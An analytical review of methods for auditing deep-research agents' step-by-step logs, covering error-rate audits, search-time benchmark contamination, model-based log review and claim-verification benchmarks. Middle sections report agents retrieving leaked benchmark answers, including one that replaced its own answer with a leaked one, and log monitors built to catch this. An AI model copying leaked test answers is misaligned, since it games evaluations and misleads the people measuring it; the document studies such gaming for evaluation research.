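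Bosse and colleagues published rates for three of the six action checks: hallucination, repeated tool calls and forgotten information. They thought o3 could classify these with high confidence and considered the results for the other failures too unreliable to report. The thought checks also had no text to assess for thinking models (those trained to reason at length before they answer), because these models did not write a separate thought in this setup and the team had not logged their internal reasoning.

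The log should contain all the evidence an auditor needs for the surviving checks. A repeated query matches an earlier one, and a forgotten link appears earlier in the log. Gullibility is harder to detect because the auditor has to know which sources deserve trust, and judging "missed the point" requires a good understanding of the task.

This selection makes sense for reliability, but it excludes some of the most important failures. In the Norvale run, the published audit would include the repeated query and the forgotten link, which only waste time, but would leave out the agent's trust in the blog.

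### The failure rates

Each rate below is the share of steps that o3 labeled with that error. The last column gives each agent's benchmark score on the live web. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears with and without extended thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran without it.

| Model | Hallucination | Repeated call | Forgotten information | Steps per run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.159 | 0.044 | 0.115 | 4.1 | 0.31 |
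| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.011 | 0.198 | 0.090 | 10.5 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.019 | 0.293 | 0.356 | 13.1 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.039 | 0.107 | 0.162 | 10.1 | 0.30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.014 | 0.236 | 0.111 | 10.8 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.014 | 0.175 | 0.171 | 14.4 | 0.48 |

A rate of 0.014 sounds negligible, but an agent has many chances to make a mistake in one run. If errors at different steps are independent and equally likely, the chance of at least one in a run of n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the rate per step. For the thinking version of Sonnet, the chance of at least one hallucinated tool call is 1 − 0.986^10.8, or about 14%. For R1 it is 1 − 0.841^4.1, or about 51%, even though its runs are less than half as long. The same calculation for the other rates gives:

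| Model | At least one hallucination | At least one repeated call | At least one case of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 51% | 17% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 90% | 63% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22% | 99% | over 99% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 33% | 68% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 14% | 95% | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 18% | 94% | 93% |

The independence assumption is doubtful, especially for repeated calls. An agent stuck in a loop may repeat itself five times in one run and never in the next. The thinking version of Sonnet averages about 2.5 repeated calls per run. If every affected run had five, about half of the runs would contain any, rather than 95%. Hallucinations can cluster too, because an agent that invents a document's name may keep searching for it. If R1's hallucinations came in pairs, they would affect about a third of its runs. The percentages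 in the second table are therefore probably too high, but it is hard to tell by how much without labels for individual runs.

R1's hallucination rate may be overstated because its logs omit its reasoning. The auditor flags a tool call if it contains information that appears neither in the thought nor earlier in the log, so a correct name that R1 remembered from training could look invented. But missing thoughts alone probably don't explain why R1's rate was eleven times as high as Sonnet's. The logs for the thinking version of Sonnet also omitted its reasoning, and its rate was the same as that of the version with visible thoughts.

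### Do newer models make fewer of these mistakes?

Bosse and colleagues conclude that repeated calls remain a problem but seem to be less frequent in newer models that score better on the benchmark. Their table gives this little support. GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, has the lowest score and the highest repeat rate. Among the other five, however, higher-scoring models tend to repeat calls more often. R1 and Mistral have the lowest scores and repeat rates of the five, and the thinking version of Sonnet has the highest of both. The rank correlation between score and repeat rate is 0.03 for all six models and 0.80 without GPT-4 Turbo. Six models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but these show no sign of a steady decline in repeated calls.

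Run length may explain some of this. An agent that stops after four steps has little to repeat, so R1's low rate may reflect early stopping more than good memory. Run length can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's runs were about as long as Gemini's but its repeat rate was roughly half of Gemini's.

The evidence that newer models forget less is somewhat better. GPT-4 Turbo forgot information at 36% of its steps, and no other model did at more than 17%. Bosse and colleagues take this as a sign that models now handle long contexts better. Again the contrast depends on one old model, and among the other five there is no clear relation between forgetting and score.

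FutureSearch also reports that hallucinations have not decreased much, since the rates for GPT-4 Turbo and Sonnet are within statistical noise of each other. This is a fair reading. Given the number of runs, GPT-4 Turbo's rate corresponds to four to eight flagged steps, and the rate for the thinking version of Sonnet corresponds to two to five. With so few errors, even a large improvement would have been hard to detect.

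FutureSearch also compares the two versions of Sonnet and infers that thinking models are more prone to getting stuck on the same calls, while non-thinking models forget more. The difference in repetition appears per step but not per run. The thinking version made 0.236 repeated calls per step against 0.175 for the non-thinking version, but its runs were shorter, and both versions made about 2.5 repeated calls per run. The difference in forgetting is clearer, with about 1.2 cases per run for the thinking version and 2.5 for the other. Both comparisons involve a single model, so they are weak evidence about thinking models in general.

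### How accurate was o3?

All of these rates depend on the auditor's accuracy, which Bosse and colleagues did not publish. They report that o3 performed the checks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and the non-thinking version of Sonnet, so they must have compared the labels with some judgment of their own. But they don't give o3's recall, its false-alarm rate or any figure for its agreement with people in the main text or the appendices.

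This matters most for rare errors. If e is the true error rate, R the auditor's recall and A its false-alarm rate, the share of steps it flags is R·e + A·(1 − e). If o3 caught 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 1% of sound steps, Sonnet's flag rate of 0.014 would correspond to a true rate of about 0.005, and about seven in ten flags on Sonnet's steps would be wrong. R1's flag rate of 0.159 would correspond to a true rate of 0.189. With a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, all the flags on Sonnet's steps could be mistakes.

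The six audited models did not include o3, so it did not grade its own runs. This avoids the bias towards a model's own text that Zheng and colleagues had looked for. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not audited either, so the audit has no rates for the two agents with the highest scores on the frozen web.

### Forgetting and low scores

Bosse and colleagues then examined whether the three failures predict an agent's score on a task. In a linear regression, forgetting had the largest negative coefficient, at −0.843 (p = 0.014), followed by hallucination at −0.653 (p = 0.055). Repeated calls had a small coefficient of −0.165 and no reliable link to the score (p = 0.626), even though they were the most frequent of the three failures for Gemini and both versions of Sonnet.

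The three failures together explain only about a tenth of the variation in scores. R-squared, the share of the variation that a regression accounts for, was 0.093 on the data used to fit the model and 0.129 on the data held back for testing. A model normally does worse on held-back data, so the higher test figure is probably a result of small samples.

The regression's intercept, which is the predicted score of a run with no errors, is −2.142, even though benchmark scores lie between 0 and 1. Every coefficient is negative, so all predictions would be below −2 on that scale. Presumably the team transformed the scores or the error rates first, but they don't describe how, so readers can't convert −0.843 into points lost on the benchmark.

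The regression also doesn't show that forgetting causes low scores, as Bosse and colleagues point out. A difficult task can lead to a longer run, which gives the agent more to forget, and the difficulty itself may lower the score. Model quality could also produce the pattern. GPT-4 Turbo forgets the most and scores the lowest, but it is an older model with many other weaknesses. A proper test would correct the step where the agent forgot something and rerun the agent from there. This is the hypothetical run in Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive error. Bosse and colleagues left the experiment to future work.

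They also checked whether Sonnet hallucinated more as its runs went on. The correlation between a step's position and the share of runs with a hallucination at that step was 0.48, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

### What the team saw in the logs

The failures that Bosse and colleagues describe from their own reading are mostly different from the ones o3 counted. Agents, especially o3 and R1, often stopped as soon as they had something that looked like an answer. In one run, o3 answered that the necessary data was unavailable and gave a guess without doing any research. The audit would record no errors in such a run, because repeated tool calls and invented information in queries can only occur when an agent uses tools. R1 averaged 4.1 steps, which fits the team's impression that it did too little.

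Weak plans are equally hard to find one step at a time. Asked for the best-performing example of a certain technology, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran a few direct searches, found a leaderboard and reported the top entry, which was wrong. In another run, o3 had to list facilities that met certain criteria. It worked through the candidates from a general search one by one, which Bosse and colleagues considered reasonable. Each step was defensible, but o3 never tried the more robust plan of listing the companies likely to own such facilities and searching for each of them.

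The team also saw agents accept answers that a moderately careful person would have rejected. They estimated that this caused perhaps 5% to 10% of failures in the best models. One task asked for the highest-quality figure available, but o3 settled for a poor one when the second search result was a much better source. Something similar happens at step 3 of the Norvale run. The taxonomy has a category for this kind of error, gullibility, but the published rates do not include it.

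In some cases the two methods would agree. The team saw o3 repeatedly search for the identifier of a government document that did not exist, which should trigger the checks for both hallucination and repetition. FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail* describes similar trouble in commercial products. Perplexity's research agent ran essentially the same search six times while looking for the number of excess deaths in the United Kingdom. On a different question, OpenAI's agent gave up too early and named the wrong source.

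Bosse and colleagues do not describe how they chose the runs they read, and they give few counts, so their account may be biased towards memorable failures. The same is true of an estimate in the comments on FutureSearch's *A guide for LLM assisted web research* (2025). After looking over results and logs by eye, a member of the team wrote that 70% to 80% of failures on Find Number seemed to be wrong assertions instead of refusals to answer. Still, Bosse and colleagues' observations suggest that the most damaging failures were largely outside the three checks, which would also help explain the low R-squared.

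### The leaderboard without the audit

Bosse and colleagues presented the automated audit as a way to report progress over time in hallucinations, tool use and forgetting. The benchmark has since grown from 91 tasks, when FutureSearch's *Deep Research Bench Leaderboard Goes Live* announced the public rankings, to 169 as of the latest update on June 10, 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.553 at high reasoning effort, and o3 has 0.452. These scores are not comparable with the 0.51 from May 2025 because the team changed some tasks and the agent's design after the paper.

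FutureSearch apparently did not continue the audit. Its leaderboard shows each model's score, cost and running time, but no error rates, and no title on its list of publications suggests a second round of step labels. Such labels would be useful because the newer Opus 4.8 scores only 0.502 at high effort, and the published figures don't explain the drop.

The team's posts on reasoning effort have the same gap. In *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, FutureSearch reported that GPT-5 scored 49.6% at low effort and 48.1% at high effort, and blamed such declines on agents that second-guess good findings and pursue marginal sources. A follow-up, *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 4.5 points and suggested that the model uses the extra reasoning to find better sources and cross-check them. These are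 claims about process errors, and a step audit at both effort levels could test them. The posts support them only with final scores, and some of the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

FutureSearch has since studied the process in other ways, mainly in forecasting. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent ranked ten features of good forecasting by how prominent they were in each agent's written rationale. The team left the search for serious mistakes to human experts, who examined Opus 4.6's forecasts on 130 questions where it had done badly and found significant errors of strategic reasoning on 24 of them. To exclude one-off slips, the team ran the agent again and kept only the cases in which it made the same error both times.

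In the forecasting leaderboard's "trace audit", FutureSearch instead checked whether Claude Opus 5's largest wins had relied on information about the outcomes. Every source that mattered to those forecasts predated the question's cutoff, and a sample of search queries contained no terms that only later events would have made relevant.

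## August 2025 to June 2026: correct answers reached without the research

Most of the errors FutureSearch counted make a right answer less likely, but other process failures raise the score. Suppose the question about Norvale's cycle paths belongs to a public benchmark, and the agent's first search returns a page that lists the benchmark's questions with their answers. The agent copies "212 km" and gets full marks. It would also get full marks if it had learned the figure in training and searched only to confirm it. An outcome grader counts both runs as successful research, but neither is good evidence that the agent could find a fact that it doesn't already know and that nobody has posted next to the question.

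### Benchmark answers in the search results

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the copying problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. In search-time contamination, an agent retrieves pages that derive from the test itself and so contain clues to the answer. Ordinary data contamination happens earlier, when test questions get into a model's training data.

The Scale AI team ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions, each asked four times). They logged the address of every source and flagged a run if an address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, require users to request access, but other users had uploaded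 open copies. Some of them had also removed the canary string, a marker that helps developers keep test data out of training.

The rule flagged about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam for all three agents, about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. The rule is crude. For Humanity's Last Exam, it matches any address containing "hle", including one with the word "athlete". The published code is case-sensitive, so it would miss "HLE" in capitals unless the team had already converted the addresses to lowercase. It also misses every copy on another site.

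Some of the logs prove that the agent used the answer, which a matching address alone can't do. In one run, Sonar Deep Research compared its own answer with the one in a Hugging Face copy and submitted the copy's answer instead.

To measure the effect, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the flagged questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Rerunning the same questions is better than comparing flagged questions with unflagged ones, which may differ in difficulty. On GPQA, that comparison hid a loss for Sonar Deep Research that appeared with the block in place.

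The overall score on Humanity's Last Exam falls much less, because only 3.4% of the questions are affected. If the 15% means percentage points, blocking the site lowers the overall score by about half a point. That could still matter in a close ranking. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 led its smaller o4-mini by only 2.2 points on this benchmark.

The half-point figure may be too low, because agents can find the same answers elsewhere. When the team excluded pages published after each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell too. But this date filter also removes legitimate new pages, and some pages have no date. The flag rates may also be specific to Perplexity's search engine, because agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link.

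### Finding the page and using the answer

An address is easy to check, but it reveals little about what the agent learned from the page. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore used a different check for each of three kinds of leak:

- **Benchmark pages.** A set of text patterns matches addresses from dataset hosts and exam-preparation sites, as well as addresses that contain a benchmark's name.
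- **The question's text.** A program finds the longest passage that the question shares with the retrieved text and divides its length by the length of the question.
- **The answer.** A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the retrieved text and decides whether it gives direct evidence for the answer.

The last check needs some understanding of the page. An exam site may list the options in a different order, so that answer B in the benchmark is answer D on the site. It may also explain the right diagnosis without printing a letter. String matching would miss many such cases, and it would falsely flag any page that mentions the right answer for some other reason.

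The team tested the model's labels against human ones on Medbullets, a set of medical exam questions, and found 100% precision and 83.3% recall. The sample was tiny, with only ten steps flagged, so the recall probably means the model caught ten of twelve. On the larger MedQA, people checked only the flagged cases, so the team could measure precision (94.9%) but not recall.

The main experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks. The first two columns of figures show its accuracy on questions with and without a suspicious address in the search results. The last column shows how often the model found the answer in the retrieved text.

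| Benchmark | No suspicious address | Suspicious address | Answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 92.8% | 88.0% | 34 of 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | 90.2% | 86.1% | 507 of 2,089 |
| MMLU, medical | 94.2% | 95.7% | 42 of 544 |
| MedXpertQA | 37.6% | 45.0% | 23 of 2,450 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 20.8% | 29.2% | 3 of 149 |
| Medbullets | 74.4% | 80.0% | 9 of 298 |

On two benchmarks the agent did worse when a suspicious address turned up, possibly because it searches longer on hard questions and so sees more addresses of every kind. Finding a page containing the answer had a much clearer effect. On MedQA, the agent's current answer was right 8% of the time before it found such a page and 90% of the time one step later. Part of this jump is an artefact, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues counted steps without an answer as wrong.

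They report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. The figure seems to come from comparing the agent's overall score of 24.8% with its 20.8% on questions without a suspicious address. That probably overestimates copying, because the model found the answer for only three of the 149 questions. Unless it missed some, copied answers can explain at most about two points. On MedMCQA, the agent found the answer to almost a quarter of the questions, and excluding them would lower its score from 87.3% to about 85%.

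Commercial products hide most of the trajectory but list the pages they visited. The team compared these pages with the first 100 MedQA questions and checked the matches by hand. For 60 of the questions, Gemini Deep Research had visited a page containing both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much. An agent can find many answers online without gaining much from them if the model already knows the material.

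### A model searches the logs for cheating

The checks described so far target leaks that somebody already expected. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to search more broadly. Their leaderboard covers 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks, and the runs cost about $40,000 in total. They examined 2,184 of the logs, from four benchmarks, with Docent, a tool that uses a language model, in this case GPT-5, to check each log against a written description of a behaviour. The description of cheating on AssistantBench covers runs whose apparent success depends on leaked answers, forbidden tools or manipulation of the grader.

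The search turned up eight cases in which an agent working on AssistantBench found a reference answer, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper on arXiv. A list of banned addresses could catch the Hugging Face pages, but it would work badly for arXiv, which a research agent has good reasons to read.

Kapoor and colleagues describe three of the cases. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer in the dataset but continued without it. In another, GPT-4.1 saw the answer in a summary on arXiv and decided not to use it. In the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the dataset was for benchmarking AI agents. An auditor that only reports "answer found" would give all three the same label, although at least two of the agents went on to do the task. Kapoor and colleagues don't give a corrected accuracy in their discussion of the cases.

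The checks of GPT-5's reliability didn't cover this search. They tested its labels for other behaviours, such as violating instructions. People reviewed 31 to 49 flagged runs on each of three benchmarks and found precisions of 0.87, 0.94 and 1.00. The team did not measure recall, because finding missed cases would have meant reading long logs in full. The real number of lookups could therefore be well above eight.

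The team's largest correction was to throw out every result from one agent on TAU-bench, a test of airline customer service. They had taken this example agent from the benchmark's official code, and analysis with Docent showed that the examples in its prompt came from the test itself. The team had already spent about $1,000 on the runs. A program that compared the prompt with the test questions would have found the overlap in seconds, but nobody had thought to run one.

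Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmark designers can't anticipate every shortcut. Their examples include cybersecurity agents that found the solutions to hacking exercises on blogs. This is a good reason to have a model read logs even where a rule would be cheaper. Once somebody knows what a leak looks like, a rule can search for it in every later run. For rare and serious incidents, they recommend a search that misses as little as possible, because people can easily weed out a few false alarms by hand.

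Log analysis can also show that a score is too low. In their own study of TAU-bench's airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues found that scores understated the best agents' abilities by almost half because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks, on a measure that requires success in all five attempts.

### Anthropic corrects its BrowseComp scores

Developers have begun to use such checks on the scores they publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a blocklist that keeps the agent's search and page-reading tools away from known leaks during Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads every transcript and flags those in which the agent may have retrieved an answer from a page about the benchmark. People review all the flagged transcripts, and every confirmed case counts as a wrong answer.

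The procedure missed some cases at first. An improved version found three more on Humanity's Last Exam, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. In March 2026, Anthropic also corrected two scores on BrowseComp:

| Setup | Newly flagged | Correction | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3 | Marked all three wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and reran the questions; 8 were still right | 86.81% | 86.57% |

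Both setups lost three questions out of 1,266, or 0.24 points, but only because Anthropic treated them differently. If it had marked all eleven multi-agent answers wrong, that score would have fallen by 0.87 points, to about 85.9%. Marking them wrong penalizes an agent that could have found the answer honestly, as the eight correct reruns suggest. Rerunning is more lenient, since the agent might remember the answer or find a leak that isn't on the list yet. A developer could publish both figures.

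These corrections are small, and a better detector might find more. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, and the people reviewing Humanity's Last Exam transcripts saw only those Claude had flagged.

### Answers the model already knows

None of these methods can reliably detect an answer that comes from the model's memory. An agent that remembers Norvale's 212 km could search for the transport department's annual report, open it, read the figure and answer, and the log would look exactly like careful research. A text search can find some hints, such as a query that contains the answer before any page has mentioned it. But the agent may never write its guess down, and a correct guess may come from reasoning about the clues in the question rather than from memory.

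Measuring how much agents depend on memory requires changing what they can look up, and *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) starts by removing their tools. Six models attempted questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA, and a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. Without searching, the models solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of each benchmark, and 38.9% on average. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, whose answers are supposed to be almost impossible to guess.

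The four attempts make these figures higher than an ordinary score would be. The test also can't distinguish a model that memorised leaked benchmark answers from one that knows the underlying facts. Keeping test answers out of training data would stop the memorising, but a model with broad knowledge could still answer many questions without research.

Another experiment used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents. The researchers removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving irrelevant and misleading ones. With tools to search this library, six models scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools at all. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

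*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this drop as a sign that agents guess from memory, search for confirmation, and go wrong when they find none. That is plausible, but an agent that took evidence seriously could fail in the same way. It might reasonably change its mind after searching a library full of misleading documents and finding no support for what it remembered. The drop shows that bad search results can override a correct memory, but it doesn't quite show that agents normally use search to confirm what they remember.

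The trajectories provide more direct evidence. The researchers traced whether each query's key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning or in a search result. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in its reasoning, and the share rose above 60% late in the runs. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

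But a query that starts in the model's reasoning doesn't necessarily come from memory. Good human researchers also form hypotheses and then search for evidence on them. In the Norvale run, searching for the department's annual report would be sensible even if the agent had no idea what the figure was.

### Questions about the last 90 days

The paper's new benchmark is meant to rule out memory as an explanation. Each of its 335 questions depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark. The facts come from databases of news events, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and the researchers left out widely reported events. Reviewers discarded a question if older pages could replace all of its recent evidence, or if any of three people solved it within half an hour.

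Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, all eleven models did much worse than on BrowseComp. These are averages over four attempts:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The abstract gives the drops as 25 to 40 points, but the detailed results for all eleven models range from 13.8 to 35.8. The best evidence that the new questions aren't simply harder is that a separate group of annotators, who had to try for at least two hours before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

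Memory probably explains much of the difference, but models that answered more questions from memory did not always lose more points. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 solved nearly twice as many BrowseComp-Plus questions as GLM 5.1, yet its score fell slightly less. Agents may also have more trouble than people with the databases and recent pages that the new questions require.

The paper's claim that older rankings no longer reliably predict performance is also too strong. DeepSeek v3.2 did rise from last place to sixth, but the rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new benchmark is still 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH.

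The benchmark only temporarily keeps models from answering from memory. A model trained after the questions' 90-day window may have seen the same facts, so a low score without tools in May 2026 doesn't guarantee that a later model will also score low. Anyone who uses the questions again has to repeat the no-tools test.

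## January and February 2026: checking every claim and action in a run

Taking away an agent's search tools shows how much it can answer from memory, but not which statements in an ordinary run came from the pages it read. To find that out, an auditor has to compare each statement with those pages. In January 2026, Zhan and colleagues published a system that does this, and used it to build DeepHalluBench, a benchmark of 100 queries, and to audit six deep-research agents. In February, *TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined similar checks with measures of accuracy and efficiency into a single score for each run.

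### From a web page to single claims

Zhan and colleagues audited five commercial agents (Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok) and one open-source agent from Salesforce. For the commercial agents, a program reads each product's progress page, and a language model sorts the text into rounds of planning, searching and summarizing. The final report counts as the last summary.

The model then splits the text into small units. It divides the user's query into sub-queries, each with one condition the answer must meet. For the Norvale question, the conditions are that the city is Norvale, the quantity is the length of its cycle paths, and the date is the end of 2024. The model also splits plans into single actions and summaries into single claims, with each claim linked to any page the agent cited for it. In a second pass, the model corrects bad splits and replaces pronouns, so that "it has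 212 km" becomes a claim about Norvale.

As instructed, the model discards the agent's opinions and any statements hedged with words such as "may" or "likely" before they reach the auditor. This keeps idle speculation from counting as an error. But a claim such as "Norvale likely has 212 km of cycle paths" would also go unchecked, however weak the agent's evidence.

### Four classes of error

In the latest version of the paper, Zhan and colleagues sort errors into propagation, intent, noise-induced and grounding errors (PING). They call all four classes hallucinations, although most people wouldn't use that word for ignoring good evidence. The first version used a scheme called PIES, which separated planning errors from summarizing errors and explicit errors from implicit ones.

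| Class | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | The agent wrongly concludes that Norvale's transport department has closed, then searches for its successor's annual report | Actions built on hallucinated claims ÷ all actions |
| Intent | The agent never looks for a figure from the end of 2024 | Irrelevant actions ÷ all actions, plus neglected sub-queries ÷ all sub-queries |
| Noise-induced | The agent retrieves the annual report but relies on the blog | Penalty for ignored evidence ÷ estimated worst penalty |
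| Grounding | The agent gives a figure that appears on none of the pages it retrieved | Fabricated and misattributed claims ÷ all claims |

To find neglected sub-queries, the auditor ranks all sub-queries by their relevance to each action and looks for a sharp drop in relevance. The auditor credits the action with every sub-query above the drop. A sub-query counts as neglected if no action in the run is credited with it.

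Under the instructions, an action counts as irrelevant only if it pursues "a completely irrelevant tangent", so the repeated query at step 4 of the Norvale run would pass. A low rate of irrelevant actions therefore doesn't mean the agent planned well.

### Fabrication and misattribution

The grounding check has two rounds. In the first, the auditor checks whether the pages the agent cited support the claims in the final report, and whether any of the pages it had retrieved support the claims it made earlier in the run.

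The auditor cuts the pages into passages of 15 sentences and picks the five most relevant to the claim. A small natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text implies another, then compares the claim with these passages. If the small model is more than 99% confident that a passage supports the claim, the auditor accepts it. Otherwise a larger model, DeepSeek V3.2, decides. In tests, the small model settled about 40% of claims without a call to the larger one.

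A claim that fails goes to a second round:

- If the claim has a citation, the auditor searches everything the agent retrieved. Support on another page makes the claim a misattribution. If there is no support anywhere, it is a fabrication.
- If the claim comes from the middle of the run, the auditor compares it with ten similar claims that have already passed. This rescues reasonable reflections, such as a remark that the agent still needs an official source. Anything else is a fabrication.

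Suppose the Norvale agent opens the blog, then reports 212 km but cites the city's page on types of cycle lane. The cited page gives no total, so the claim fails the first round. The blog supports it in the second round, so the verdict is misattribution. If the agent had reported 221 km, no page would support the claim and the verdict would be fabrication. A developer can fix a misattribution by correcting the citation, but fixing a fabrication requires more research or a different answer.

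The auditor checks whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true. By this definition, an agent has fabricated a correct figure if it remembers the figure but never finds a page for it, and an agent that copies a mistake from the blog passes. The auditor may also label a well-supported claim a fabrication if it misses the supporting passage.

A later auditor by Wang and colleagues keeps a similar ledger of claims, but uses it to mark the spans that rely on unsupported ones.

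### A penalty for ignored evidence

For noise-induced errors, the auditor groups similar passages into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the sub-queries. A cluster counts as used if at least one of its passages supports a claim the agent made. Each ignored cluster gets a penalty of S × N / R, where S is the number of passages in it, R is its rank and N (its inversion count) is the number of lower-ranked clusters the agent used.

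Suppose the passages for the Norvale question form three clusters: two passages from the annual report, three from news stories and one from the blog, ranked in that order. If the agent uses two clusters and ignores one, there are three possibilities:

| Ignored cluster | Size | Inversions | Rank | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 |
| News stories | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
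| Blog | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |

The score is the total penalty divided by an estimated worst case, in which the agent ignores the highest-ranked clusters and uses all the others. Here the worst case is ignoring the annual report, which gives a penalty of 4.

That estimate can be too low if a lower-ranked cluster is large. With ten news passages instead of three, the penalty for ignoring the news would be 10 × 1 / 2 = 5, and the score would be 1.25. Zhan and colleagues accept this risk because finding the worst case by brute force would take far too long. They found that about three quarters of clusters contain only one to three passages, which makes such cases uncommon.

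A harder problem is that an agent may have a good reason not to use a passage. It might leave out a news story because the figure in it is out of date. If the story ranks high, the agent still gets a penalty.

Zhan and colleagues report that agents favour information that many passages repeat. The clusters Gemini used contained 4.0 passages on average, and the ones it ignored contained 2.5. But the paper's definition of a used cluster could produce such a gap without any preference for repetition, because a larger cluster has more chances to count as used. An agent with an independent 20% chance of using each passage would use 20% of single-passage clusters and 59% of four-passage clusters (1 − 0.8⁴). A follow-up test compared clusters of similar relevance, which doesn't remove the larger clusters' advantage.

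### Is the auditor right?

Zhan and colleagues tested the claim check on two fact-checking datasets. It was right on 95.2% of claims from FEVER, a collection of statements to check against Wikipedia, and on 87.3% of claims from SciFact-Open, which covers scientific research.

Both figures may overstate performance. The small NLI model has "Fever" in its name, presumably because its training data included FEVER. The SciFact-Open test also looks easier than the original, because the evidence has to be found among far fewer abstracts. Zhan and colleagues describe 809 claims and 2,064 abstracts, while *SciFact-Open* (2022) introduced a collection of 500,000 abstracts, on which systems developed with smaller collections lost at least 15 points of F1.

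The two annotators who labelled 20 runs, or about 8,800 units, checked the parts of the system that these datasets can't test: how the program had parsed the web pages, how the model had split the text, and whether the verdicts on actions, sub-queries and propagation were right. Their kappa of 0.83 measures how well they agreed with each other, not with the auditor. They did not check the fabrication verdicts, so the evidence for those comes almost entirely from FEVER and SciFact-Open.

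In the first round, the annotators found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed. The team used the adjudicated labels to rewrite the auditor's prompts, and the share fell to 46% in the second round and 4% in the third. The team used the same 20 runs to correct the prompts and to check them, so the 4% is not an independent test, and the share on new runs could be considerably higher. The 4% is also hard to interpret because it comes to about 18 units per run, while the paper's top audit grade, which the auditor received, allows at most five minor discrepancies.

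A fact-checker's accuracy on simple facts may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on research reports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) collected claims from real deep-research reports and checked them against the scientific literature. Four standard fact-checkers judged between 52.5% and 58.5% of the claims correctly. About 59% of the claims were supported, so a checker that approved every claim would have done slightly better.

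The best checker, built by Huang and colleagues, reached 87.2% with GPT-5. It reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them. The same checker could be used to dispute earlier versions of the labels, with experts deciding each dispute, and this may have tilted the final labels in its favour. It is also expensive, at $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or about $330 for a run with 286 claims, the average in Zhan and colleagues' sample.

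Human experts weren't a reliable standard either. PhD-level specialists who judged reports in their own fields without help were right on only 60.8% of hidden test claims, most of which contained deliberate errors. They reached 90.9% after reviewing the arguments of three successive AI checkers.

Huang and colleagues tested whether claims were true, which is harder than testing whether a retrieved page supports them, so their results don't show that the DeepHalluBench auditor is wrong half the time. But even at the error rates from FEVER and SciFact-Open, the auditor would give 14 to 36 wrong verdicts in a run with 286 claims. At the rates DeepHalluBench reports for the six agents, the auditor would flag 62 to 92 claims in such a run, so wrong verdicts could make up a large part of the flagged claims.

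### Six agents on difficult queries

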